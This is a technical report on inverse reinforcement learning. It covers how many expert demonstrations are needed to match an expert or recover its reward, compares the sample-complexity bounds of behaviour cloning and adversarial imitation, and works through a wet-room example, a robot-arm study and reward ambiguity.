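# Expert demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning: how many are needed, how good they must be, and what can replace them

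## How inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from recordings of its behaviour. They represent this goal as a reward, which is a numerical score for each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, and the learner finds by trial and error a way of acting that collects a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for IRL in 2000. Researchers have since used it to teach advanced manoeuvres to a remote-controlled helicopter and to predict the routes of taxi drivers, as Arora and Doshi recount in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

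Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is attractive because many goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, lane choice and many other factors. Though competent drivers, they did not believe they could state the exact weights. But someone has to provide the demonstrations, and a common objection to IRL is that it needs too many, of too high a quality, for most practical uses.

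### States, actions and rewards

Most IRL methods describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and dynamics. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns each state, or each state-action pair, a number for how desirable it is. A policy π specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

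A policy is good if its runs collect a high total reward on average. Where every run has the same number of steps, that number is the horizon, and the total is a plain sum. Where runs have no fixed end, researchers multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

V(π) = average of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

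Discounting future rewards has much the same effect as using a finite horizon. A discount factor γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps.

A demonstration, or trajectory, is a record of an expert doing the task once, as a sequence of states and usually actions. "Expert" is a loose term. In robotics, it typically means a human operator or an existing control program, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026).

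A recurring example in this report is a robot that has to cross a room where part of the floor is wet. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each wet cell adds a penalty of w. The expert acts on some value of w; the learner knows the map and the step penalty but not w. The states are the cells of the floor, the actions are moves to a neighbouring cell, and the dynamics are deterministic. One demonstration is one crossing. In layout A, the short route has 4 steps and 2 wet cells, and the dry route has 7 steps. Layout B has the same short route, but its dry route has 10 steps.

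### The loop: guess, solve, compare, revise

Nearly all IRL algorithms alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. The role of the demonstrations is clearest in Abbeel and Ng's version, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = θ · φ, where φ lists the features and θ their unknown weights. In the wet room, the features are steps and wet cells, and the weights are −1 and −w. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature along its runs, and the policy's value is θ · μ(π).

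The demonstrations enter the algorithm at one point only. The learner averages the feature totals over the recorded runs to get an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. From there:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights θ, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
3. If that margin is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
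4. Otherwise treat θ as the true reward, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, and compute that policy's feature expectations.
5. Add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of μ_E. That is enough to match the expert's performance, whatever the true weights are, because for any θ of length at most 1

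| θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E | ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Later methods change step 2. Many rewards fit the same recordings, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, finds the most random behaviour that reproduces the expert's feature expectations. In a deterministic environment, a run's probability then grows exponentially with its total reward.

Step 4 takes the most computation, since each pass solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem. The learner needs either a model of the dynamics or practice runs (environment interaction). Practice runs take up no expert time, but on a physical robot they take time and can cause damage.

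### Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state, without inferring a reward and without a model of the environment or practice in it. Its known weakness is covariate shift, in which small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes larger errors. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between behaviour cloning and IRL with a robot that must drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction missing from the recordings. An IRL method can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference on streets the expert never used.

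Adversarial imitation learning falls between the two. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner trains until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner's reward for a step is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the step came from the expert.

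Researchers disagree about whether GAIL counts as IRL. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat it separately because it never produces an explicit reward. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, list it among the popular IRL methods, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it and maximum entropy IRL to the same optimisation problem. The distinction matters when someone reports how many demonstrations "IRL" needs. If adversarial training fully succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell the expert from the learner, so its final score gives little information about what the expert wanted. A GAIL experiment can therefore show that a few demonstrations are enough to act like the expert without showing how many are needed to learn the expert's reward.

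### Matching the expert and recovering the reward

Those are two different goals, and much of the confusion about data requirements comes from running them together.

The first goal is for the learner to perform as well as the expert in the setting of the demonstrations. The usual measure is the imitation gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only this gap, and they say that their algorithm need not find the true reward.

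One of their experiments shows that a policy can imitate a demonstrator very well even when the learned weights don't reflect the demonstrator's preferences. In a driving simulator, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned policy also spent all its time in the middle lane. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. Going by those weights alone, the best response to a closed middle lane would be to leave the road, although nothing in the demonstrated style called for that.

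The second goal is a reward that still works when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward should keep working better than a policy, because a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the preferences behind it stay the same. How to measure success is less obvious for this goal. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is a poor test, since multiplying a reward by a positive factor leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, but changing it in only a few states can alter behaviour a great deal.

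In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) test a learned reward in a set of environments that differ only in their dynamics (including where runs start). For each environment, they compute the best policy for the learned reward and score that policy by the expert's true reward. They then report the largest shortfall from the best achievable score, which is the imitation gap in the least favourable environment.

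In the wet room, a robot meets the first goal in layout A if it takes the expert's route. To meet the second goal, it must estimate w well enough to choose the right route in layout B, where it may never have seen the expert cross the room.

### The argument that demonstrations hold IRL back

The common objection has four steps:

1. IRL needs many demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations must be near-optimal.
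3. Such data are costly or impossible to obtain.
4. Therefore the applications of IRL are limited.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make nearly all of this argument about imitation learning as a whole. They write that many algorithms need large volumes of data, especially for long tasks, that good demonstrations can be expensive or infeasible to collect, and that reliance on expert optimality limits where the methods apply. Liu and Zhang criticize IRL specifically, writing that collecting enough demonstrations for every scenario is "prohibitively expensive, limiting the applicability of traditional IRL". The argument also appears well outside the field. *HiDVFS* (2026), a paper about managing the speed and voltage of processors, repeats it as background, calling the dependence on expert demonstrations a significant limitation.

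The first premise is ambiguously worded. Liu and Zhang are describing a robot that must pick up mugs of many shapes from many places, and their complaint is about covering all those variations. The robot could still need very few demonstrations to pick up one mug from one place.

IRL methods often assume that the expert is optimal or nearly so, but not all of them require it. Arora and Doshi report that IRL usually takes the observed agent to follow an optimal policy, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) finds a similar assumption, a single near-optimal expert, in behaviour cloning and GAIL. Abbeel and Ng required only that the expert be trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and their learner matches the expert's performance whether it is good or bad.

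Researchers widely agree that demonstrations are costly, but these works give little detail. Villin and colleagues point out that each robot demonstration requires a skilled human operator, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the cost as given. The cost motivates both Villin's group and Liu and Zhang to develop methods that need fewer demonstrations. Arora and Doshi instead observe that recorded behaviour is often easier to get than a complete policy. Their example is an existing set of motorway traffic recordings, which nobody had to stage for a robot.

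The opposite claim, that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, goes back at least to Abbeel and Ng. They tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. It approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by a learner that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one. Two cruder copying rules never reached that level. In the driving simulator, a single two-minute drive per style was enough, but they could judge the result only by eye because there was no true reward to measure it against.

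IRL needed fewer demonstrations than copying on the grid because the learner was given the dynamics and the fact that the reward was constant within each of 64 large blocks. It had to use the demonstrations to determine 64 weights, whereas the copying learner had to learn the expert's action in each of 16,384 cells. When Abbeel and Ng also specified which blocks carried any reward, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations. Prior knowledge replaced some of the expert data, so the advantage should shrink where that knowledge is missing or wrong.

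More recent results support the same conclusion. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on three simulated legged robots with ten, five, three and one demonstrations. Cutting the number of demonstrations from ten to three changed the score by about 1% on two of the robots and lowered it by a quarter on the third. A single demonstration gave between 75% and 91% of the ten-demonstration score. All these results measure performance, so they are evidence against the first premise only for the first goal.

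*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly recommends IRL when expert demonstrations are limited, and cloning when they are abundant and cover the relevant situations. The paper also calls IRL "generally sample inefficient", but this probably refers to practice runs, since it appears beside the need for repeated interaction with the environment. The two statements are compatible because a method can need few demonstrations but many practice runs.

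Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that, before their work, the proven guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning and improved only slowly as demonstrations were added. One might expect IRL to have the stronger guarantees, because it can exploit the dynamics and cloning cannot.

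## How many demonstrations it takes to match an expert

The slow guarantees for IRL go back to Abbeel and Ng, who proved how many demonstrations are enough for their algorithm to match the expert. For a task with 15 features and ordinary accuracy requirements, that number is about 19,000. Their own driving task had 15 features, and they recorded only one drive for each driving style.

### A guarantee of 19,000 drives

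The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E from m recorded runs by taking the average, μ̂_E. The proof bounds the error in this estimate and then bounds how much that error can reduce the learner's performance.

1. Each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so its discounted total over a run lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1.
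2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, applies to averages of m independent numbers of this kind. The chance that the average misses the true mean by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m).
3. With k features, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k exp(−2τ²m). This step is the union bound.
4. The learner may lose ε in total. Half of that goes to the tolerance at which the algorithm stops, which leaves ε/2 for the distance between μ̂_E and μ_E. This distance is at most √k times the largest error in any one feature, so an error of ε/(2√k) per feature is small enough. On the scale of step 1, that means τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k).
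5. Put this τ into step 3 and require the result to be at most δ, the accepted chance of failure. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

With that many demonstrations, the imitation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

If the learner may fall short of the expert by a tenth of the largest possible total reward, so that ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, and a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features and about 100,000 for the 64 features of Abbeel and Ng's grid. For each driving style, 19,000 two-minute drives would take about 640 hours. On the grid, where Abbeel and Ng could measure the result, the learner came close to the expert's performance with a handful of demonstrations.

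The formula gives a number that is always enough for any environment, expert and true weights, but most tasks are much easier than the worst case it covers. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the feature totals, so it must cover a feature whose total is zero in half the runs and the maximum in the other half. Real demonstrators vary less than that. The driver who kept to the middle lane had the same lane feature throughout the drive. In the wet room, an expert with a fixed start and a fixed route makes the same crossing every time, so one demonstration gives the exact feature totals, while the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for the room's two features.

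The proof also counts each run as a single observation, however long it is. But a two-minute drive in the simulator had 1,200 time steps and many encounters with other cars, so much of the averaging happened within the drive.

The factor k has a different origin, and it turned out to be avoidable. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, obtained a bound without it. Because the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. The √k in step 4 is therefore unnecessary. Their condition is

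m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ), with ε′ at most ε/3.

Dividing ε by three multiplies the count by nine, so this formula requires fewer demonstrations than the old one only when there are more than nine features. With the same settings as before, it gives about 11,500 demonstrations for 15 features and 14,100 for 64. These figures assume that the learner is told whether each feature is good or bad. Otherwise, the method has to include every feature twice, once with each sign, which adds about a tenth to the count.

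Syed and Schapire believed that the smaller count held for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too, so the saving comes from their proof rather than their new method. Their method treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the least favourable reward. Given whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, it can produce a policy better than the expert's, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm only matches the expert.

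Neither bound avoids the square of ε. Halving the imitation gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

### Cloning and the length of the task

The corresponding guarantee for behaviour cloning improves faster with data but gets worse as the task gets longer. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) derives it for a task with S states, H steps per run and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The cloned policy repeats the expert's action wherever the recordings contain one and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

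For an expert who never varies, the learner can go wrong only in a state that no demonstration visited at that step of the run. Take a state that the expert reaches with probability p. All m demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so it adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the chance of an unpleasant surprise. That product is small for common states, because the recordings almost certainly include them, and small for rare states, because the learner almost never meets them. It is always below 1/m. Summing over S states gives a chance of at most S/m at each step, and at most SH/m over the whole run. A learner that goes wrong may lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H. The imitation gap is therefore at most of the order of

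S H² / m.

Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this gap. If the task is twice as long, keeping the gap the same takes four times as many demonstrations.

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that every method, not only cloning, faces the squared horizon when the dynamics are unknown. Their worst case is an environment with one dead end, where there is no more reward. In every other state, the expert's action leads to a randomly drawn new state, and any other action leads to the dead end. Most states are so rare that m demonstrations miss many of them, and a learner that reaches a missed state can only guess the expert's action. The limit remains even if the learner practises for m runs and the expert tells it what to do at every state it visits.

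Knowing the dynamics helps because the learner can plan how to recover from a mistake instead of only copying the expert's actions. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in two. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state after leaving those familiar ones, then plans a policy for the unfamiliar states that matches those frequencies. The gap falls to the order of S H^{3/2}/m. For a run of 100 steps, that is ten times smaller than the gap for cloning, ignoring constants.

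Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, then proved that H^{3/2} is the best possible dependence on the horizon when the learner knows the dynamics and there are at least three states. They also showed that assuming the expert is optimal can help a lot when the dynamics are known, but makes no difference in the worst case when they are unknown. In tasks with known dynamics, three states and a reward only at the final step, their algorithm uses this assumption to reach a gap of about 1/m, regardless of the horizon. Without the assumption, no algorithm can reliably reach even √H/m on such tasks. Classical IRL usually assumes both known dynamics and an optimal expert, so these results give some support to the idea that it should need less expert data than cloning.

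The same paper compares demonstrations with reward, the other source of information about a task. An ordinary reinforcement learner, with no expert but a reward after every step, has a gap of about √(H³SA/m) after m practice runs, where A is the number of actions. Ignoring constants, to reach an acceptable gap of ε it needs HA/ε times as many runs as an imitator needs demonstrations. For 100 steps, four actions and an acceptable gap of 10, that is about 40 practice runs per demonstration.

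### One rule for every step

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed much of cloning's supposed handicap without changing what practitioners do. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual training objective for neural networks that predict actions. The learner searches a set Π of candidate policies for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

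imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / m,

where |Π| is the number of candidates and R is the largest total reward a run can collect. The horizon does not appear in the formula. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the gap down to a tenth of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The older analysis multiplied the chance of an error per step by the number of steps and by the loss an error could cause. Foster and colleagues instead consider whole runs. The learner either agrees with the expert throughout or disagrees at some first step, after which it loses at most R. Up to that step, the learner has been in exactly the states the expert would have been in, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the learner's own runs as on the expert's. Drifting into unfamiliar states therefore adds no extra loss.

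This result is compatible with the proof that no method can avoid the squared horizon, because the two make different assumptions about the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a separate rule at each step, so seeing its action in a state at step 3 doesn't help the learner predict its action in the same state at step 4. The learner must therefore learn H separate rules. This makes log|Π| in Foster and colleagues' formula proportional to H, and when R also grows with H, the gap grows with H squared. If the expert follows one rule throughout, log|Π| stays fixed and the gap grows only in proportion to H. In the wet room, the right move from a given cell does not depend on how many steps the robot has taken, so one visit to the cell at any time is enough to learn it. Foster and colleagues note that almost all practical imitation learning uses the same network at every step.

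For policies of this kind, they also found a task with two states and two actions on which no algorithm can get the gap below the order of H/m, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can question the expert during practice. Knowing the dynamics therefore doesn't guarantee IRL an advantage over cloning. Whether it helps depends on the task and on the kind of policy the expert follows.

Matching a less predictable expert takes more demonstrations. When the expert chooses among actions at random, the gap between the learner's reward and the expert's shrinks only as 1/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations. For tasks with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for random experts, but it applies to the average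 over many possible sets of demonstrations, in which lucky and unlucky fits offset each other. The size of the 1/√m part of the error depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, with equal results, that variation adds nothing to the error.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at different task lengths. With the reward scaled to the same range, the gap stayed level as the walking task got longer and shrank slightly in the game. The experts in these tests were trained with reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about human demonstrators. The theory also assumes that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, which is hard to verify when the expert is a person. Foster and colleagues expect cloning's instabilities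 to occur in practice, for reasons that these assumptions leave out.

### GAIL: few demonstrations and many practice runs

Adversarial imitation saves expert data in a different way. Standard IRL first recovers a reward and then trains a policy on it, which is indirect and can be slow. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) therefore introduced GAIL, a method that directly learns the policy this procedure would have produced.

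In terms of the classifier's output D, GAIL looks for

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

Here E_expert and E_π are averages over the expert's recorded pairs and the learner's own pairs. The last term rewards randomness in the policy, which is measured by H(π); H does not mean the horizon here. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes the training loop, which alternates small classifier updates with policy updates. The policy updates use trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

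GAIL's classifier can reuse the same demonstrations in every round, but the learner's own state-action pairs go out of date whenever the policy changes, so each round needs new practice runs. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes GAIL as efficient in its use of expert examples but clearly not in its use of interaction with the environment.

Adversarial methods can need far less expert data than cloning. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Ho and Ermon's experiments on simulated walking and running, adversarial methods could nearly match an expert from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, which was not enough for cloning. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a method closely related to GAIL. It measures the mismatch between expert and learner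 by total variation distance, the sum of the absolute differences in how often they visit each state-action pair. With one demonstration, cloning fell short of the expert's total reward by about 2,540 points and the adversarial method by 33. With ten, the shortfalls were about 1,400 and 7.

Cloning did much worse when the task was longer. When runs lasted 100 steps, one demonstration was enough for both methods, and cloning had the smaller average gap to the expert, 3 points against 16. At 2,000 steps, cloning fell more than 6,200 points short of the expert, while the adversarial learner slightly outscored the expert.

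This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' analysis. Their bound is informative only when the number of demonstrations, m, exceeds 8 log(2|Π|/δ). Below that, the bound is compatible with the learner losing the entire reward, so it gives no useful guarantee for a single demonstration at any horizon.

### Where mistakes are fatal, and where they leave no trace

Older theory could not explain these results. The standard bounds for adversarial methods are at best on the order of H√(S/m), which is no better than the trivial limit of H (the episode length) when there are fewer demonstrations (m) than states (S). Xu and colleagues looked for the property of walking tasks that lets these methods succeed with so few demonstrations. On Hopper, a wrong action makes the robot fall, which ends the run.

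The smallest example has two good states, A and B, and a dead end. A run has two steps and begins in A or B with equal probability. The expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to A or B with equal probability, while the other action gives no reward and leads to the dead end. The learner has two demonstrations, one from A to A and one from A to B, so it has never seen what the expert does in B at the first step.

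Cloning has to guess in B. It starts there half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases, losing both units of reward each time, so the gap is 0.5. The adversarial learner compares the states and actions of its own runs with those in the recordings. Its choice in B doesn't affect the mismatch at the first step, but the wrong action leads to the dead end, which the expert never reaches, and so increases the mismatch at the second. If the learner takes the expert's action in B with probability β, it reaches the dead end in a fraction (1 − β)/2 of its runs, and the total mismatch over both steps is 2 − β. This is smallest at β = 1, so the learner picks the right action in B even though it has no example from that state.

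Xu and colleagues proved that this works at every step except the last, which has no later states where a mistake could show up. In environments of this type, the gap is at most on the order of min(1, √(S/m)), regardless of the horizon. The proof assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. A learner that doesn't know them has to use practice runs to estimate which states its policy leads to, which is why GAIL needs so many practice runs.

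They also tested an artificial environment with 19 good states, one dead end and 1,000 steps. From one demonstration, cloning lost nearly all of the 1,000 available points, while the adversarial learner lost 0.71. Part of that gap arose because their version of cloning kept a separate table for each step, so one demonstration filled in only 1,000 of 19,000 entries. With a single table for all steps, the same demonstration would probably have covered all 19 states. Hopper is better evidence that the adversarial learner's advantage is real, because its states are continuous and no learner can memorise them.

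The advantage disappears in a second type of environment, where every action leaves the state unchanged, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect later steps. The expert's action earns 1 and any other action earns 0. In this environment, the adversarial method's worst-case gap is again of order H√(S/m).

It can make mistakes even in states where it has seen the expert act. Suppose each run has a single step and starts in state A or B with equal probability, and that four of ten demonstrations start in A and six in B. The expert's action in A then has frequency 0.4 in the recordings, but the learner will be in A half the time. If it takes the expert's action in A only 80% of the time, it matches the 0.4 exactly, and its overall mismatch is no greater than if it had copied the expert perfectly, but it loses 0.1 points per run on average. Cloning would lose nothing because it has examples of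 the right action in both states. MIMIC-MD avoids the problem by copying the expert wherever a recorded action exists and matching frequencies only elsewhere.

Real tasks fall between these extremes. Walking is close to the favourable one, while sorting parcels on a conveyor belt is closer to the unfavourable one, because the next parcel arrives whether or not the robot put the last one in the right bin. The success of adversarial imitation on simulated robots is a poor guide to how many demonstrations the method will need for tasks like parcel sorting.

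### A robot arm and one human demonstrator

Unlike trained agents, human demonstrators hesitate and vary from one run to the next, which could change these numbers. The variation puts them in the slower regime of Foster and colleagues' theory. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports a detailed recent measurement with human data, but only for cloning.

The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded demonstrations on an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, by moving a second arm that the robot copied. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so the full set of 200 contained just under an hour of movement. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on the same nested subsets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations and tested each on ten fixed arrangements of the balls, with a 30-second limit.

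ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, except for their image encoders, which had general-purpose pretraining. SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models pretrained on data from other robots. Each figure in the table is the share of 20 to 50 test runs that succeeded.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
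| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy (pauses removed) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 did far better than ACT. ACT needed between 50 and 100 to learn the task, and with 100 or more it did at least as well as π0.5. Pretraining helps here in much the same way as the known features did on Abbeel and Ng's grid. Because a pretrained model already encodes how arms reach for objects, fewer policies are plausible, and fewer demonstrations are enough to single one out.

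Recordings of the test runs show that ACT reached the ball more reliably when it had more demonstrations. With 12, the arm always moved, but in 47 of 60 runs it closed its gripper without having the ball between the jaws. With 25 and 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it again. With 100 and 200, it reached the ball in all but one of 120 runs. π0.5 reached the ball reliably with 25 or more demonstrations, and most of its remaining failures came from losing its grip or knocking the ball away.

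The flat parts of the curves are harder to interpret. Cowling trained every policy for the same number of steps, so training on 200 demonstrations used each recorded frame about 17 times less often than training on 12. π0.5 may have stopped improving because it needed longer training. Its lead over ACT at 12 and 25 demonstrations is clear, but ACT's lead at 100 and 200 could be due to chance. All the results come from one task and one operator, and the test arrangements lay within the area that the demonstrations covered.

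The same number of demonstrations can produce very different results depending on how the model is trained. When Cowling adjusted only a small set of weights added to π0.5, 0.07% of the model, it succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. When he trained the whole part of the model that produces actions, with the same demonstrations and the same number of training steps, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

The other concerns the operator's habits. At the start of each recording, the operator typically waited almost three seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, and in 106 of 110 runs the arm never started. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. SmolVLA, which learned from the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200 runs, which accounts for the dip in its results after 50 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA plan about 1.6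 seconds ahead, so at the start of a recording the correct prediction was to stay completely still. ACT plans 3.3 seconds ahead and never froze. But π0.5 plans no further than SmolVLA and never froze either, so plan length can't be the whole explanation. A simulated expert trained to collect reward quickly would be unlikely to pause, so experiments with such experts probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

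After each test run of up to 30 seconds on the study's physical arm, the operator spent about 20 seconds putting the balls back. An adversarial learner would need such a reset after every practice run, so on this table it might need fewer demonstrations without saving the operator much time. Replacing demonstrations with practice makes much more sense in a simulator, where resets take none of the operator's time. Xu and colleagues used a simulator to obtain their results from a single demonstration.

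## What repeated demonstrations cannot reveal about a reward

The counts so far are the numbers of demonstrations needed to match the expert's performance. When the goal is to recover the expert's reward, additional demonstrations can help very little. In the wet room, a perfect expert can cross a thousand times and reveal no more about the wet-cell penalty w than on the first crossing.

### A perfect expert in the wet room

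The expert knows w and always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. In layout A, the short route has four steps and two wet cells, for a total of 4 + 2w, and the dry route totals 7. If the expert takes the dry route, then 7 ≤ 4 + 2w, so the learner can conclude only that w ≥ 1.5. The expert would take the dry route every time whether w were 1.6 or 600, so more demonstrations in this layout cannot help the learner choose between those values.

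In layout B, the dry route costs 10. If the expert takes the short route there, then 4 + 2w ≤ 10, so w ≤ 3. One crossing in each layout puts w between 1.5 and 3, which crossings in layout A alone could not do, however many there were. In general, if the dry route has e extra steps and avoids k wet cells, the expert's choice shows whether the penalty is above or below e/k.

The number of demonstrations is therefore different from their coverage, which is the range of relevant situations they visit. Even a new layout helps only if its threshold e/k falls between 1.5 and 3. If the dry route takes 14 steps, for example, the threshold is 5, so the learner can already predict that the expert will get wet.

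Larger data sets usually help in practice because real demonstrations are rarely exact repeats. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips. Trips between different places involve different trade-offs among traffic, distance and hills, so a large set of trips covers many of them.

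Repetition also helps if the expert is unreliable in a predictable way. Suppose the probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost, so that the ratio of short to dry crossings in layout A is exp((3 − 2w)/λ), where λ measures how random the expert is. If λ is 1 and the expert stays dry in 73% of crossings, w is 2, and a thousand crossings would be enough to estimate w to within about 0.07. But the learner has to know λ, because if λ is 2, the same 73% means that w is 2.5.

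### The set of rewards that fit

In the wet room, the learner knew everything about the reward except one number. Usually it knows much less, and very different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, which is called reward ambiguity. The feasible reward set contains all the rewards consistent with the behaviour under a stated assumption about the expert. Here the assumption is that the expert is optimal, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines such sets for imperfect experts too.

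Ng and Russell described the set in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whatever action the expert takes in each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives each state's value, the discounted total reward the expert collects from that state on. Multiplying these values by P_a₁ gives the average value of the next state after the expert's action, and multiplying them by P_a gives the average after the alternative. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

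A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) note in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward is useless because it also makes every other policy optimal. Ng and Russell avoided it by choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states, according to The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*. These rules produce a single reward, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it.

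Excluding the zero reward leaves a much more general ambiguity, called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the discounted rewards from potential-based shaping are added up along a trajectory, every term cancels except the one for the starting state. The agent does not control that state, so the same policies remain optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, this shaping is the only kind of change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics.

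Suppose that, in the wet room without discounting, we change the reward so that it adds 5 points for stepping into a strip of floor by the window and subtracts 5 for stepping out. Every crossing starts and ends outside the strip, so the changes cancel and every route keeps its original total. No recording of a crossing could therefore show whether the expert's reward includes these changes.

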